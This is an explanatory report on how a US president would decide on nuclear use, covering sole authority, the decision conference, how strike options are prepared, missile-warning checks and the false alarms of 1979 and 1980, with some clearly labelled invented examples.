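# How a president would decide on nuclear use: the decision conference, automated tools and human control

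## The president's authority and the purpose of the conference

A nuclear decision conference is a secure voice or video call in which the president of the United States hears an assessment of a threat, reviews the available nuclear options, questions a few advisers and decides whether to order a strike. The people on the call would probably be in several places, including the Pentagon and military headquarters in Nebraska and Colorado. Most of the options would come from plans that military staffs wrote long before the crisis. In the worst case, with missiles already in flight, the president would have a few minutes to decide, but in a regional war the decision could take days.

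### Who may order nuclear use

The president alone can authorize the use of nuclear weapons and needs nobody's consent, an arrangement usually called sole authority. This authority includes using them first, since the United States has never adopted a no-first-use policy.

These sources agree that the president decides on nuclear use, but they differ somewhat on the legal basis. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, treats the authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, also traces it to Article II of the Constitution. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a history and analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, puts more weight on policy tradition, with the commander-in-chief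 role as its legal support. She dates the first formal statement of the rule to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper known as NSC-30 that left the decision to "the Chief Executive". The Defense Department reaffirmed the rule in a 2024 report to Congress. The difference over the legal basis would matter if Congress tried to change the arrangement, because a tradition is presumably easier to change than a constitutional power.

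The president's sole authority to order nuclear use began as a restraint. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General George Marshall wrote on a memo about a third bomb that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". In 1948 President Truman told his defense secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. The weapons of the time had no locks, so whoever held one could set it off. Today, as Knight-Boyle points out, the main argument for sole authority is speed, because one person can decide within the flight time of a missile.

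If the president dies or cannot serve, the authority to order nuclear use passes to the successor. The vice president is first in line, and the Presidential Succession Act determines who follows. Chambers and colleagues think this means someone can always legitimately give the order. But the law can't guarantee that this person is reachable, or that everyone on the call knows who now holds the office. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, Reagan was separated from his military aide, and hospital staff threw away the clothes that held the president's authentication card. The FBI later found the card in a trash can there.

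Early Cold War presidents dealt with this problem by giving orders in advance. In 1959 President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders codenamed Furtherance called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. President Johnson revised them after all his advisers at an October 1968 meeting recommended doing so. Later presidents withdrew the remaining advance permissions, and the last formal one seems to have ended in 1992. Robert Kehler, a retired general who commanded US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), told Knight-Boyle that the government had come to see the risks as greater than the benefits.

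Chambers and colleagues say a president could still delegate launch authority in theory. The one suggestive phrase in the public record is in *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi* (Milley, 2021), which mentions the "duly deputized alternates or successors" of the president and the defense secretary. But that passage describes how messages reach military commanders, so it is weak evidence that anyone else holds launch authority now.

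### Advice and consent

The same memo is the best public source on what the conference is for, but it is easy to misread. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior military officer, wrote it for Congress to explain a call in which House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had asked him about President Trump's ability to launch nuclear weapons. He wrote that "a decision conference is required for authentication and to verify presidential orders", and that its purpose is to make sure the president is fully informed and to discuss legality and proportionality.

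The chairman of the Joint Chiefs almost certainly has no veto over a launch, even if his participation is described as "required". Milley placed himself in the "chain of communication" and said that by law he is not in the chain of command. *Clarifying the Issue of Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (Trachtenberg, 2021) objects to any suggestion that a launch needs the chairman's involvement, because the chairman advises and has no operational control. The procedure does require someone to confirm that the person giving the order is the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) says the defense secretary might help do this, but an officer in the Pentagon's command center could do it instead.

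A president must go through other people to send a nuclear order but has no legal duty to ask their opinion. PBS's *Why Milley secretly secured nuclear codes* reported that neither the chairman of the Joint Chiefs nor the defense secretary is in the chain of command for a launch, yet senior officials expect a president to consult them. Allies have no guarantee of being consulted either. In NATO guidelines of 1962, the United States and Britain said they would consult the alliance about nuclear use "if time permits".

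The law of war places a real but narrow limit on the president's authority. At a 2017 hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Kehler testified that the military "does not blindly follow orders" and that a nuclear order must be legal. It must meet the tests of military necessity, distinction (between military targets and civilians) and proportionality. According to PBS's *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (2017), he told the senators that officers may refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service considers legal doubts more likely to lead to further consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Knight-Boyle notes that launch crews would have almost no information about why an order had come. The judgment would therefore fall to a few senior officers at the command center and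 STRATCOM, and nobody can know in advance whether they would refuse.

### NC3 and the people on the call

The conference is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, procedures and links through which leaders get warning, confer and direct nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the requirement for the whole system as "always/never", meaning that a valid presidential order must always get through and a weapon must never go off by accident or without such an order.

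The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook, divides the work into five functions:

- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on friendly and enemy forces and on events worldwide.
- Planning: writing plans for nuclear use and changing them as needed.
- Decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider nuclear use.
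- Force direction: putting a decision into effect, including a decision to stop.
- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

The conference is part of the decision-making function. It draws on monitoring for the threat assessment and on planning for the options, and if the president gives an order, force direction takes over. These functions are sequential on paper, but Cortino and Murphy expect them to blur in a crisis. A president might ask whether more missiles are coming, which requires more monitoring, or ask for a smaller strike, which requires more planning. Chambers and colleagues describe a loop between assessing the situation and working out responses, which may or may not end in an order to use nuclear weapons.

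A senior officer at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon would convene and manage the call. The defense secretary is the senior civilian adviser on military matters. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs is by statute the president's principal military adviser, and also runs the command system that connects the president to the forces. STRATCOM plans and commands US nuclear operations from Omaha, Nebraska, and its commander would probably brief the president on the options. The commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organization in Colorado Springs, judges whether an attack on North America is under way. The Department of Defense assigns the equivalent job for other regions to the STRATCOM commander, who may therefore have to describe both the threat and the possible responses.

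Milley also lists legal counsel among the primary participants, without specifying whose. His list ends with "and others". Neither his list nor the Defense Department's list of advisers names the secretary of state or the national security adviser. They might well join, but the published descriptions cover the military side of the call in much more detail than the diplomatic side.

A military aide, usually a major or an officer of equal rank, accompanies the president everywhere with the emergency satchel, or "football". The satchel is a briefcase of about 40 pounds that holds communications equipment and a book of preplanned options, which are strikes whose targets, forces and expected effects have been worked out in advance. The aide has no say in the decision but may be the only person physically with the president who knows the procedure well. Chambers and colleagues report that the military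 has been training aides to help the president through it.

Any of these people could be out of reach in an emergency, but the order requires only the president (or a successor) and someone to authenticate and transmit it.

### Minutes or days

A lot of confusion about nuclear decisions comes from mixing up two situations that Chambers and colleagues distinguish. In a "highly constrained" situation, the president has minutes to decide, and in a "constrained" one, hours or a few days.

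| | Minutes | Hours or days |
|---|---|---|
| Typical trigger | Warning of a large missile attack on the United States | An adversary's use of nuclear weapons in a regional war |
| Source of the time pressure | Missile flight time | Fear of further strikes, a worsening military position, wavering political support |
| Main forum | Conference call | National Security Council meetings, with conference calls alongside |
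| Likely options | Preplanned | Preplanned and then adapted, or new |
| Likelihood, according to Chambers and colleagues | Least likely extreme case, and the most dangerous | Most likely extreme case |

A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the US coast perhaps half that. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that detecting the attack, convening the call and sending an order would leave the president less than ten minutes to think. The pressure comes mostly from US land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos. To use them before the incoming warheads destroy them, an option called launch under attack, the president would have to give the order very soon. The president could also wait, since submarines on patrol would very likely survive. US policy under several administrations has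 been not to depend on launching at the first warning.

In a regional war there is no such deadline. If an adversary exploded a nuclear weapon over a battlefield in Europe or Asia, the president might feel pressed to respond before a second strike, or before allies lost their nerve, but how long to wait would be a political and military judgment. Advisers could meet in person, gather better intelligence and ask planners for an option suited to the situation.

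The division isn't exact. A president trying to destroy another country's nuclear forces before it uses them might have hours or only minutes to decide, depending on the intelligence. In some cases the president would start the process. Knight-Boyle, borrowing from the political scientist Peter Feaver, distinguishes between the military waking up the president and the president waking up the military. In the second case, with no attack under way, officers would have time to ask what was going on and bring in other advisers.

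An argument that is strong for a surprise attack can be weak for a longer crisis. Almost no one thinks a president could consult Congress with warheads twenty minutes away, but there might be time on the third day of a crisis. The Cold War problem of answering a surprise attack still shapes the whole system, and Chambers and colleagues found that military training had only recently moved away from its heavy focus on that scenario.

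### Human control and public knowledge

The phrase "human control" covers two separate questions: whether the president should decide alone or need someone else's agreement, and how far machines may shape the decision or replace the person making it. In his 2017 testimony, Kehler gave the official position on the second question: "Nothing happens automatically." The United States has since promised to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a system cannot take a given action until a person authorizes it.

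That addresses the risk of AI replacing human decision-makers better than the risk of AI influencing them. Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general, supports keeping the launch decision human. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he worries less about a computer launching missiles than about AI in intelligence and conventional military systems shaping what leaders believe is happening, possibly without their knowing it. Requiring a second person's agreement does little good if both people are relying on the same wrong information.

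Secrecy limits how fully either question can be answered. The general procedure, the offices involved and the existence of the option book are public, but the plans, conference scripts and exact response times mostly aren't. Milley listed the governing texts, including a presidential policy directive and ten volumes of the chairman's emergency procedures, and said they were classified. Kehler warned senators that there were limits on what he could say "even if some aspects of this matter are discussed openly by others", so an official's silence about a published detail neither confirms nor refutes it. Outsiders have had to reconstruct much of what they know. Knight-Boyle relied partly on interviews with Kehler and a former Joint Staff official, while Chambers and colleagues reviewed government documents, interviewed 33 experts and put the sensitive details in a classified annex.

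Even full clearance would leave some questions unanswered. The United States has used nuclear weapons in war only in August 1945, before this system existed. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the written directive for those bombings, which Truman did not sign. According to Chambers and colleagues, every false missile warning since then was recognized as false before a president had to decide on nuclear use. Officials know how a president would behave on the call only from exercises and from how presidents have behaved in other kinds of crisis.

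## How nuclear options are prepared before a crisis

Work on a nuclear option begins with written guidance from the president. According to the Department of Defense, this guidance covers strategic objectives, force posture and planning for nuclear use. The defense secretary adds more detailed policy, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs instructs the military commands on how to develop and coordinate their plans. STRATCOM produces the plans.

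Civilian officials in the Defense Department shape the guidance and review the resulting plans. Vice Admiral Richard Correll, President Trump's nominee to command STRATCOM, described their roles in 2025 in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. The under secretary of defense for policy leads the work on nuclear guidance, and an assistant secretary reviews the military's contingency plans. Each level fills in what the level above left open, so the people who write the plans have a lot of influence over what a president can choose.

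### From a target to a strike

STRATCOM and the regional commands, which run US military operations in areas such as Europe and the Pacific, propose and select the targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency then estimates how well each target would withstand a nuclear explosion and gives it a "vulnerability number". Planners use this number to choose a weapon, an aim point and a height of burst. They then work out which missiles or aircraft could deliver the weapon, how soon these would be ready, and whether the strike would interfere with other operations.

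The handbook's measure of a planned strike is damage expectancy, the probability that it does at least the required damage to a target. The calculation has two steps:

- Probability of arrival = weapon system reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability to penetrate
- Damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

Prelaunch survivability is the chance that the weapon survives an enemy attack before launch, and probability to penetrate is the chance that it gets through the enemy's air defenses. As an invented example, suppose a missile has a reliability of 0.90, a 0.95 chance of surviving until launch and no defenses to get past. Its probability of arrival is 0.90 × 0.95 × 1.00, or about 0.86. If a weapon that arrives has a 0.90 chance of doing the required damage, the damage expectancy is about 0.77.

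A planner who needs better odds can assign a second weapon to the same target. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works rises to about 0.95. Planners can also use two different delivery systems, so that a fault in one type of missile doesn't make both fail. A demanding damage requirement can double the number of weapons in an option without changing its purpose.

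Planners also have to analyze how close a strike would come to civilians and friendly forces. To limit the harm, they can lower the explosive yield, use a more accurate weapon, divide one large target among several smaller weapons, move the aim point, or set the burst high enough to avoid significant fallout. Limiting harm often makes the strike less effective, since a smaller explosion that spares a nearby town may also do less than the required damage.

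The military develops nuclear options in consultation with legal counsel and applies the tests of necessity, distinction and proportionality to them, according to *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a study of how each president from Truman to Biden dealt with nuclear authority. This early review is valuable because no lawyer could properly examine a large strike plan in five minutes. But it can't settle whether a strike would be lawful, because proportionality depends on what the strike would gain on the day and who would be near the target. A review done two years earlier would have had to assume both.

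### What a president would see

In July 1963, the Joint Chiefs gave President Kennedy an early version of the satchel's book of options, now known as the "black book". It came with casualty estimates, presented in "cartoons and color schemes to make the thing more understandable", according to a history of the satchel by Burr (2025), an analyst at the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified US records.

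The layout of the current book is secret. The Defense Department says only that a president would hear how likely a strike is to achieve its objectives, and what its diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications would be. The sheet below is invented, including its country, targets and numbers. In the scenario, Country X has exploded one nuclear weapon over US forces in a regional war.

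**Invented example: Option B, limited response against Country X**

| Item | On the president's summary | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Prevent further nuclear attacks by aircraft | Why Country X's leaders would stop there, and what they might do instead |
| Targets | Three military air bases | The age of the intelligence, and whether the nuclear-armed aircraft are still at the bases |
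| Forces | Six warheads from a submarine, two for each base | How other nuclear powers might interpret the launch |
| Timing | All explosions within an hour of the order | What the United States could learn by waiting a day |
| Expected effects | 95% chance of closing each base | 86% chance of closing all three |
| Civilian deaths | 20,000 to 60,000 | Assumptions about wind and population, and which causes of death the estimate includes |
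| Legal review | Lawful under the planning assumptions | Whether those assumptions still hold |
| Alternatives | Option A (one base), Option C (all military airfields) | A conventional attack, negotiation, or no strike for now |

Each omission is reasonable by itself, because a page that included everything would be useless in a crisis. But the omissions tend to make the strike look more certain than it is. The 86% figure, for instance, assumes that the three attacks succeed or fail independently. If the aircraft left the bases last night, the strike could do all the planned damage and still fail to achieve its objective.

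The casualty estimate is particularly suspect. Briefing papers from 1977, published by the National Security Archive (2024), describe a computer program called COBRA that estimated deaths from blast, initial radiation and six months of fallout. They do not mention deaths from fire, hunger or the loss of medical care. Burr, who edited a collection of the declassified Cold War estimates, concluded that they regularly understated deaths and destruction.

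A president could ask about anything missing from the page, but the briefer might not know the answer. In June 1977 the Joint Staff was confident that duty officers in the Pentagon's command center could explain the procedure, but less sure that they could answer questions about an option's consequences. The STRATCOM commander should be better prepared. Still, the quality of the summary matters more than in other military decisions. Chambers and colleagues point out that presidents usually set the goals of an operation and leave the details to commanders, but must approve a specific course of action for nuclear use.

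### How the menu grew

Before 1960 each military service had its own nuclear war plan, and the only choice was massive destruction. President Eisenhower then approved merging these plans into the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. The Joint Chiefs had recommended a mix of targets that included Soviet nuclear forces, command centers, the resources that sustained the war effort, and population centers. Burr describes the first SIOP as a "one-shot plan" that would have launched thousands of weapons at the Soviet Union and its allies at once, causing scores of millions of casualties.

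Eisenhower told an aide that a briefing on the war plans had frightened "the devil out of me". After a briefing on the effects of a nuclear war, Kennedy said, "And we call ourselves the human race." *A Sobering Duty* concludes that presidents were generally horrified by the plans they inherited, but their horror took decades to change the plans much.

During the 1961 Berlin crisis, Kennedy asked about his military options and learned how few he had. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told him that after some initial conventional attacks, the conflict would escalate to all-out nuclear war. The two men then had the SIOP split into separate options, so that a president could strike first or retaliate, and could attack military targets alone or cities and industry as well. Even the military-only strikes would have killed enormous numbers of people, and according to Kos and Gibbons, few people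 took the smaller options seriously.

In 1969 the smallest option in President Nixon's briefing used 1,750 nuclear weapons. Burr (2005) writes in *The Nixon Administration, the 'Horror Strategy'* that Nixon and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, were appalled and sought more credible options, for both moral and strategic reasons. Kissinger wanted threats that an opponent might believe, and asked how anyone could "rationally" decide to kill 80 million people. Many Pentagon officials doubted the value of limited strikes. They worried that a small nuclear war would escalate, that allies would object, and that smaller options would make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons.

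Nixon signed a directive calling for limited options in January 1974. In April, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger issued guidance telling commanders to develop a range of attacks, from limited to major (National Security Archive, 2020). Yet the next SIOP, in 1976, had no limited options. A year later, briefing charts listed five "selected attack options" for a mounting crisis, but the Air Force chief of staff, David Jones, still saw a need for "more alternatives".

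Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official who worked on nuclear targeting from the 1980s, blamed the military planners. By his account, civilians who asked for details of the plan waited months and were then told they had "no need to know". Miller's office took over targeting policy in 1985, and his team then made sure that President Reagan had options that really were limited, more than a decade after Nixon's directive. Miller was a party to the dispute, so his account may be one-sided, but the contents of the 1976 plan support it.

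Presidents also ran out of time. Carter ordered more flexible options in July 1980, six months before leaving office, and the Reagan administration soon replaced the resulting guidance with its own. Under President George H. W. Bush, Miller's team reviewed the whole target list and found that 3,500 strategic weapons would be enough, fewer than the START I arms control treaty would have allowed. President Clinton's 1997 guidance dropped the requirement to be ready to win a long nuclear war.

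The SIOP lasted until 2003, and STRATCOM now maintains what officials call a family of plans. Congress has continued to ask for more choices. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Consider the Nomination of Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll* (2025), Senator Deb Fischer said the STRATCOM commander must give the president "a broad array of options". She worried that an adversary might use a single small nuclear weapon, believing the United States had no suitable response.

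### Preplanned and adapted options

Planners can't foresee every crisis, so they need to be able to change a preplanned option, or build a new one, to fit a crisis under way. This is called adaptive planning. STRATCOM began to develop a system for it in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed and the likely opponent became harder to predict. Staff prepared options against generic targets and, according to Kos and Gibbons, could tailor them to a particular threat "in a matter of months", which was fast for the time but far too slow for a crisis that lasts days.

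Preplanned options suit a decision that must be made in minutes, because there is no time for new targeting work or a new legal review. The choice of forces is also limited. Chambers and colleagues note that only land-based missiles and submarines on patrol are ready to strike at very short notice, since bombers need time to prepare. With hours or days to decide, a president could send an option back and ask for fewer targets, lower yields or a different timetable.

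William Odom, a military aide in the Carter White House, doubted as early as 1977 that anyone could write useful limited options in advance. He considered them a "useful staff exercise" but not "products for actual presidential choice". He cared about how quickly the military could prepare a smaller strike in response to the political guidance given at the time. The argument still makes sense, because a limited strike is meant to affect what particular leaders do next, and planners can't know those leaders' situation beforehand. But a staff that has already studied the targets should be able to adapt a plan faster than a staff starting from nothing.

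Chambers and colleagues found that STRATCOM could adapt its plans if directed to, but expected this to be difficult under time pressure, especially when nuclear strikes had to fit into a conventional war. The regional commands would be fighting that war, and they had not made combined nuclear and conventional planning a priority since the end of the Cold War. Much of the knowledge needed is therefore split between STRATCOM, which knows the nuclear forces, and the regional command, which knows where its own troops and aircraft are and what it hopes to achieve next.

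In the invented strike on Country X, a regional commander might have pilots near one of the bases, allied soldiers downwind of another and a conventional attack on the third planned for the same evening. The nuclear plan would have to account for all three, which would be difficult because the positions might have changed again by the time the two staffs agreed on revisions. Allied governments might have to coordinate their own forces too. In its 2018 nuclear review, the Pentagon told the commands to plan and train together, but in written answers in 2025 Correll still described the integration of nuclear and non-nuclear forces as work in progress.

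### How seldom presidents have rehearsed

In early 1962, Kennedy asked what he should say to the Pentagon's war room to launch an immediate strike, and how the people there would know it was really him. Carter was the first president known to have practiced with a simulated attack. He did so on October 6, 1977, in an exercise code-named Ivory Item.

The exercise took months of trial runs to set up. In one, Defense Secretary Harold Brown couldn't get all the commanders onto a secure line, and in another the duty officer failed to connect Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. When Carter joined, more than 20 people were on the call. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, remembered a "cacophony of voices" and Carter asking how he could take advice from people when he didn't know who they were. Brzezinski had the number of participants cut, and the Joint Chiefs ordered the destruction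 of any tapes or transcripts. Carter's decision in the exercise is still secret.

The exercise also exposed a problem with the book of options, which Carter found too complicated. He asked for a shorter checklist. White House staff wrote afterwards that military planners had produced the thick "Decision Handbook" after years of guessing what a president would want to know "without a single clue from the President". That November, Carter went through the procedures with his senior advisers in a session that had taken eleven months to schedule. He wrote in his diary that no president had done this before, "which is unbelievable". He also seems to have asked about deaths in Eastern Europe, although the Archive found no sign that he challenged the choice of targets.

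Reagan was briefed on nuclear war more than he practiced for it. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes sessions on the war plan and emergency procedures before his inauguration, and an accelerated course in command and control in November 1981. In February 1982 military leaders briefed him on the SIOP ahead of an exercise called Ivy League 82. They told him that a Soviet surprise attack could kill 80 million Americans and would probably target the places where he might take shelter. Reagan was to sit in on some sessions of the exercise but not play the president, so he would have seen how the system worked without having to choose an option.

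It is unclear whether any president since Carter has taken part in a comparable simulation. A witness told a congressional panel that "everybody else sent a delegate", according to The Cipher Brief's *Can Congress Require the President to Be More Involved in Nuclear Drills*. The Archive treats the question as open. The Joint Chiefs had the records of the 1977 exercise destroyed, so a lack of documents is weak evidence that later presidents never practiced.

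In 2021 the House Armed Services Committee proposed requiring every president to join a large exercise in the first year of each term. The law Congress passed is milder. Its text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §499b*, says only that the national security adviser "is encouraged" to take part in STRATCOM's annual exercise in even-numbered years through 2032. The official version on GovInfo also requires a report after each exercise that names the main participants, describes any problems in senior leaders' decision-making and records whether anyone briefed the president, so Congress can find out who did not take part.

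The president's advisers may be no better prepared. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to advise on nuclear use had minimal experience of the process, and they proposed regular training and a crisis handbook. Senior officials have little time for exercises, and some may fear that a poor performance would leak. An official who has done only one exercise may also rely on it too heavily in a real crisis that unfolds differently.

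### The dispute over menus

Preparing options in advance lets specialists check the targets, estimate the casualties and raise legal objections while there is still time to address them. Kennedy's experience over Berlin shows the danger of a president having too few options, all of them catastrophic.

Critics worry that a list of strikes leads a president to ask which strike to order rather than whether to use nuclear weapons at all. The declassified record of 1977 gives them some support. The procedure for responding to a surprise attack offered three options: a reduced version of a major attack, the full version, and a third that the Archive's analysts think was possibly a strike by the forces already on alert. The briefing papers also listed two "major disadvantages" of the reduced attack, which the analysts read as a hint that the planners preferred the larger one. The published description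 does not mention diplomacy or waiting as a response with advantages of its own.

Moniz and Nunn (2019), in *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, trace this emphasis to the fear of a nuclear Pearl Harbor, which led Cold War officials to design procedures for speed and efficiency. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020), a former missile officer, wanted to remove first use and launch on warning from the president's options and leave only retaliation after an attack. Because he objected to particular options, his objection would apply even if the summary were perfectly balanced.

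Chambers and colleagues reply that critics mistake one part of the process for the whole. They describe nuclear strikes as a small part of a "vast menu" that also includes diplomatic, economic and conventional military measures, and say a president could choose them, but not by default. Correll told the Senate that advice to a president would probably weigh the consequences of using strategic forces against those of not using them.

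The reply is convincing for a crisis that lasts several days, when the National Security Council would meet and diplomats would have a say. It is weaker if the president has only minutes to decide. Chambers and colleagues themselves reported in 2019 that the United States had few non-nuclear weapons that could hit strategic targets promptly. Burr is sure that the satchel also contains non-nuclear strike plans, but those would only give the president another way to attack.

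Neither side has much evidence about how a menu affects a president's choice. One scholar called nuclear strategy the "imaginary science" because nobody has experience of a nuclear exchange, according to the Arms Control Association's review of Fred Kaplan's history of nuclear planning. One modest remedy would be a separate page in the black book on waiting, listing the forces that would survive, the information likely to arrive in the next hour and the options that would remain. The public record doesn't show whether the book already has such a page.

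## How a warning is checked and a conference is called

In a missile attack on the United States, the process would begin with tactical warning, or sensor evidence that an enemy has already launched. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors soon after launch, and ground-based radars then track the missiles in flight. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, the military wants both kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, because a fault or natural event that triggers a false alarm from a satellite is unlikely to trigger one from a radar as well.

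Hart and Goldwater called it a "fundamental and critical design feature" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The two senators were investigating false alarms that had sent bomber crews to their aircraft twice in one week. Their inquiry is still one of the best public guides to how a warning gets from a sensor to the president, although some of the radars and command posts have changed since.

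### From a satellite to the president's phone

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, estimated the timings for a missile attack from Russia:

1. About one minute after launch, satellites detect the rocket plumes and send the data to warning teams at NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon's command center.
2. By the fourth minute, the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must state their confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America: none, medium or high. They also brief their commanders.
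3. Between the fourth and ninth minutes, if the confidence is medium or high, officers call the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach.
4. Between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, the teams confirm the attack, and computers update their predictions of where the warheads will land.

On this timeline, a president who answered the call in the sixth minute would hear only satellite evidence, because the radars would not yet have detected anything. The radar evidence would arrive during the conference. Dual phenomenology would therefore protect the decision, but it would not prevent a call based on satellite evidence alone. Blair's times are estimates, but Hart and Goldwater gave the same order: satellites first, then coastal radars for missiles from submarines, and several minutes later the radars that watch for missiles from Russian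 territory.

The analysts have about three minutes to judge whether the signal makes sense before they state a confidence level. They can check whether the sensors are working normally, whether other sensors that should detect the missiles do, and whether the numbers and directions look like an attack. They can also consider the order in which the sensors should detect missiles. In June 1978 a computer error in one radar system set off a seven-minute conference. Carter's aide William Odom wrote in *Daily Report Item* (1978) that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start, because this radar was one of the last in the warning sequence and would not have been the first to detect real missiles.

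A stated confidence level can also mislead the people who hear it. At 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon put Odom on a call about a missile that a West Coast radar had apparently detected heading for the sea off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), he described how "chilling" it was to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with high confidence that also turned out to be falling space debris. A tired listener could easily mistake high confidence that a radar is tracking a real object for high confidence that an attack is under way.

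It isn't entirely clear who would call the president. NORAD answers to the defense secretary, so Pentagon officers might ask the secretary for approval first, or go straight to the White House if they couldn't reach the secretary. According to Blair, STRATCOM shares the job of alerting the president and might reach the president first, perhaps by cell phone.

### Why most conferences end early

In 1979 and 1980 there were three levels of conference, and Hart and Goldwater published the number of each for an eighteen-month period.

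| Conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | Duty officers at four command posts | 3,850, of which 147 dealt with a possible threat to North America |
| Threat Assessment Conference | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 4 |
| Missile Attack Conference | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

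The first level of conference was routine because the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, and other heat sources in the atmosphere or on the ground can look like a rocket. Soviet missile tests also set off these calls. Duty officers dismissed most tests quickly because the missiles were usually heading somewhere harmless. The NORAD commander ended a conference by judging whether the evidence showed a threat.

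Each higher level of conference brought in more senior people. A Threat Assessment Conference could also order steps to help forces survive an attack, such as launching airborne command posts. Under White House procedures from 1977, it was supposed to become a Missile Attack Conference at once if NORAD's assessment was medium or high.

Hart and Goldwater wrote in 1980 that no Missile Attack Conference had ever taken place. Huessy argues in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* that none has brought in a president since then. Huessy advocates land-based missiles, and the records that could confirm the claim for recent decades are secret.

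### What a second alarm is worth

An invented example shows why the rule about two sources matters. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way at any given check is 1 in 1,000,000. Each sensor detects a real attack with probability 0.99 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.001.

In a billion such checks, an attack would be under way in 1,000, and a single sensor would detect 990 of those attacks. The same sensor would give about a million false alarms in the remaining checks. The chance that any one alarm signals a real attack is therefore 990 in roughly 1,001,000, or about 0.1%.

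A second sensor whose errors are independent of the first sensor's would also sound an alarm in 980 of the 990 detected attacks, but in only about 1,000 of the million false alarms. When both sensors sound an alarm, the chance of an attack is about 50%. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990.

But suppose the second sensor repeats the first one's error half the time, perhaps because both send their data through the same faulty computer. The two then give a false alarm together about 500,000 times instead of 1,000. The chance that a joint alarm means a real attack falls to about 0.2%, so the second alarm adds almost no evidence of an attack.

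**Invented example: chance that an attack is real**

| Evidence | Calm period (1 in 1,000,000 beforehand) | Crisis (1 in 1,000 beforehand) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two independent alarms | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, where the second repeats half of the first one's errors | 0.2% | 66% |
| One alarm, while a second working sensor shows nothing | 0.001% | 1% |

The odds are about 1,000 times higher in the crisis column than in the calm column, so context matters as much as an extra sensor. Advisers are right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but engineers can measure a sensor's error rate over years of operation, while the chance of attack in a crisis is a guess. An intelligence report that wrongly led the president's advisers to expect war would distort how they read every later alarm.

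Independent sensors can confirm that a missile is real, but not why it was launched. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that one missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference, which lasted about five minutes.

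### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got into the live warning display at NORAD's headquarters. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which at the time ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that the display had all the signs of an all-out attack, and that low international tension helped officers doubt it.

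SAC and the Pentagon also received some sensor data directly, bypassing NORAD's computers. In a memo to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Brown wrote that officers noticed the contradictions within a minute. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and detected none. Brown said the conference dismissed the warning in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes.

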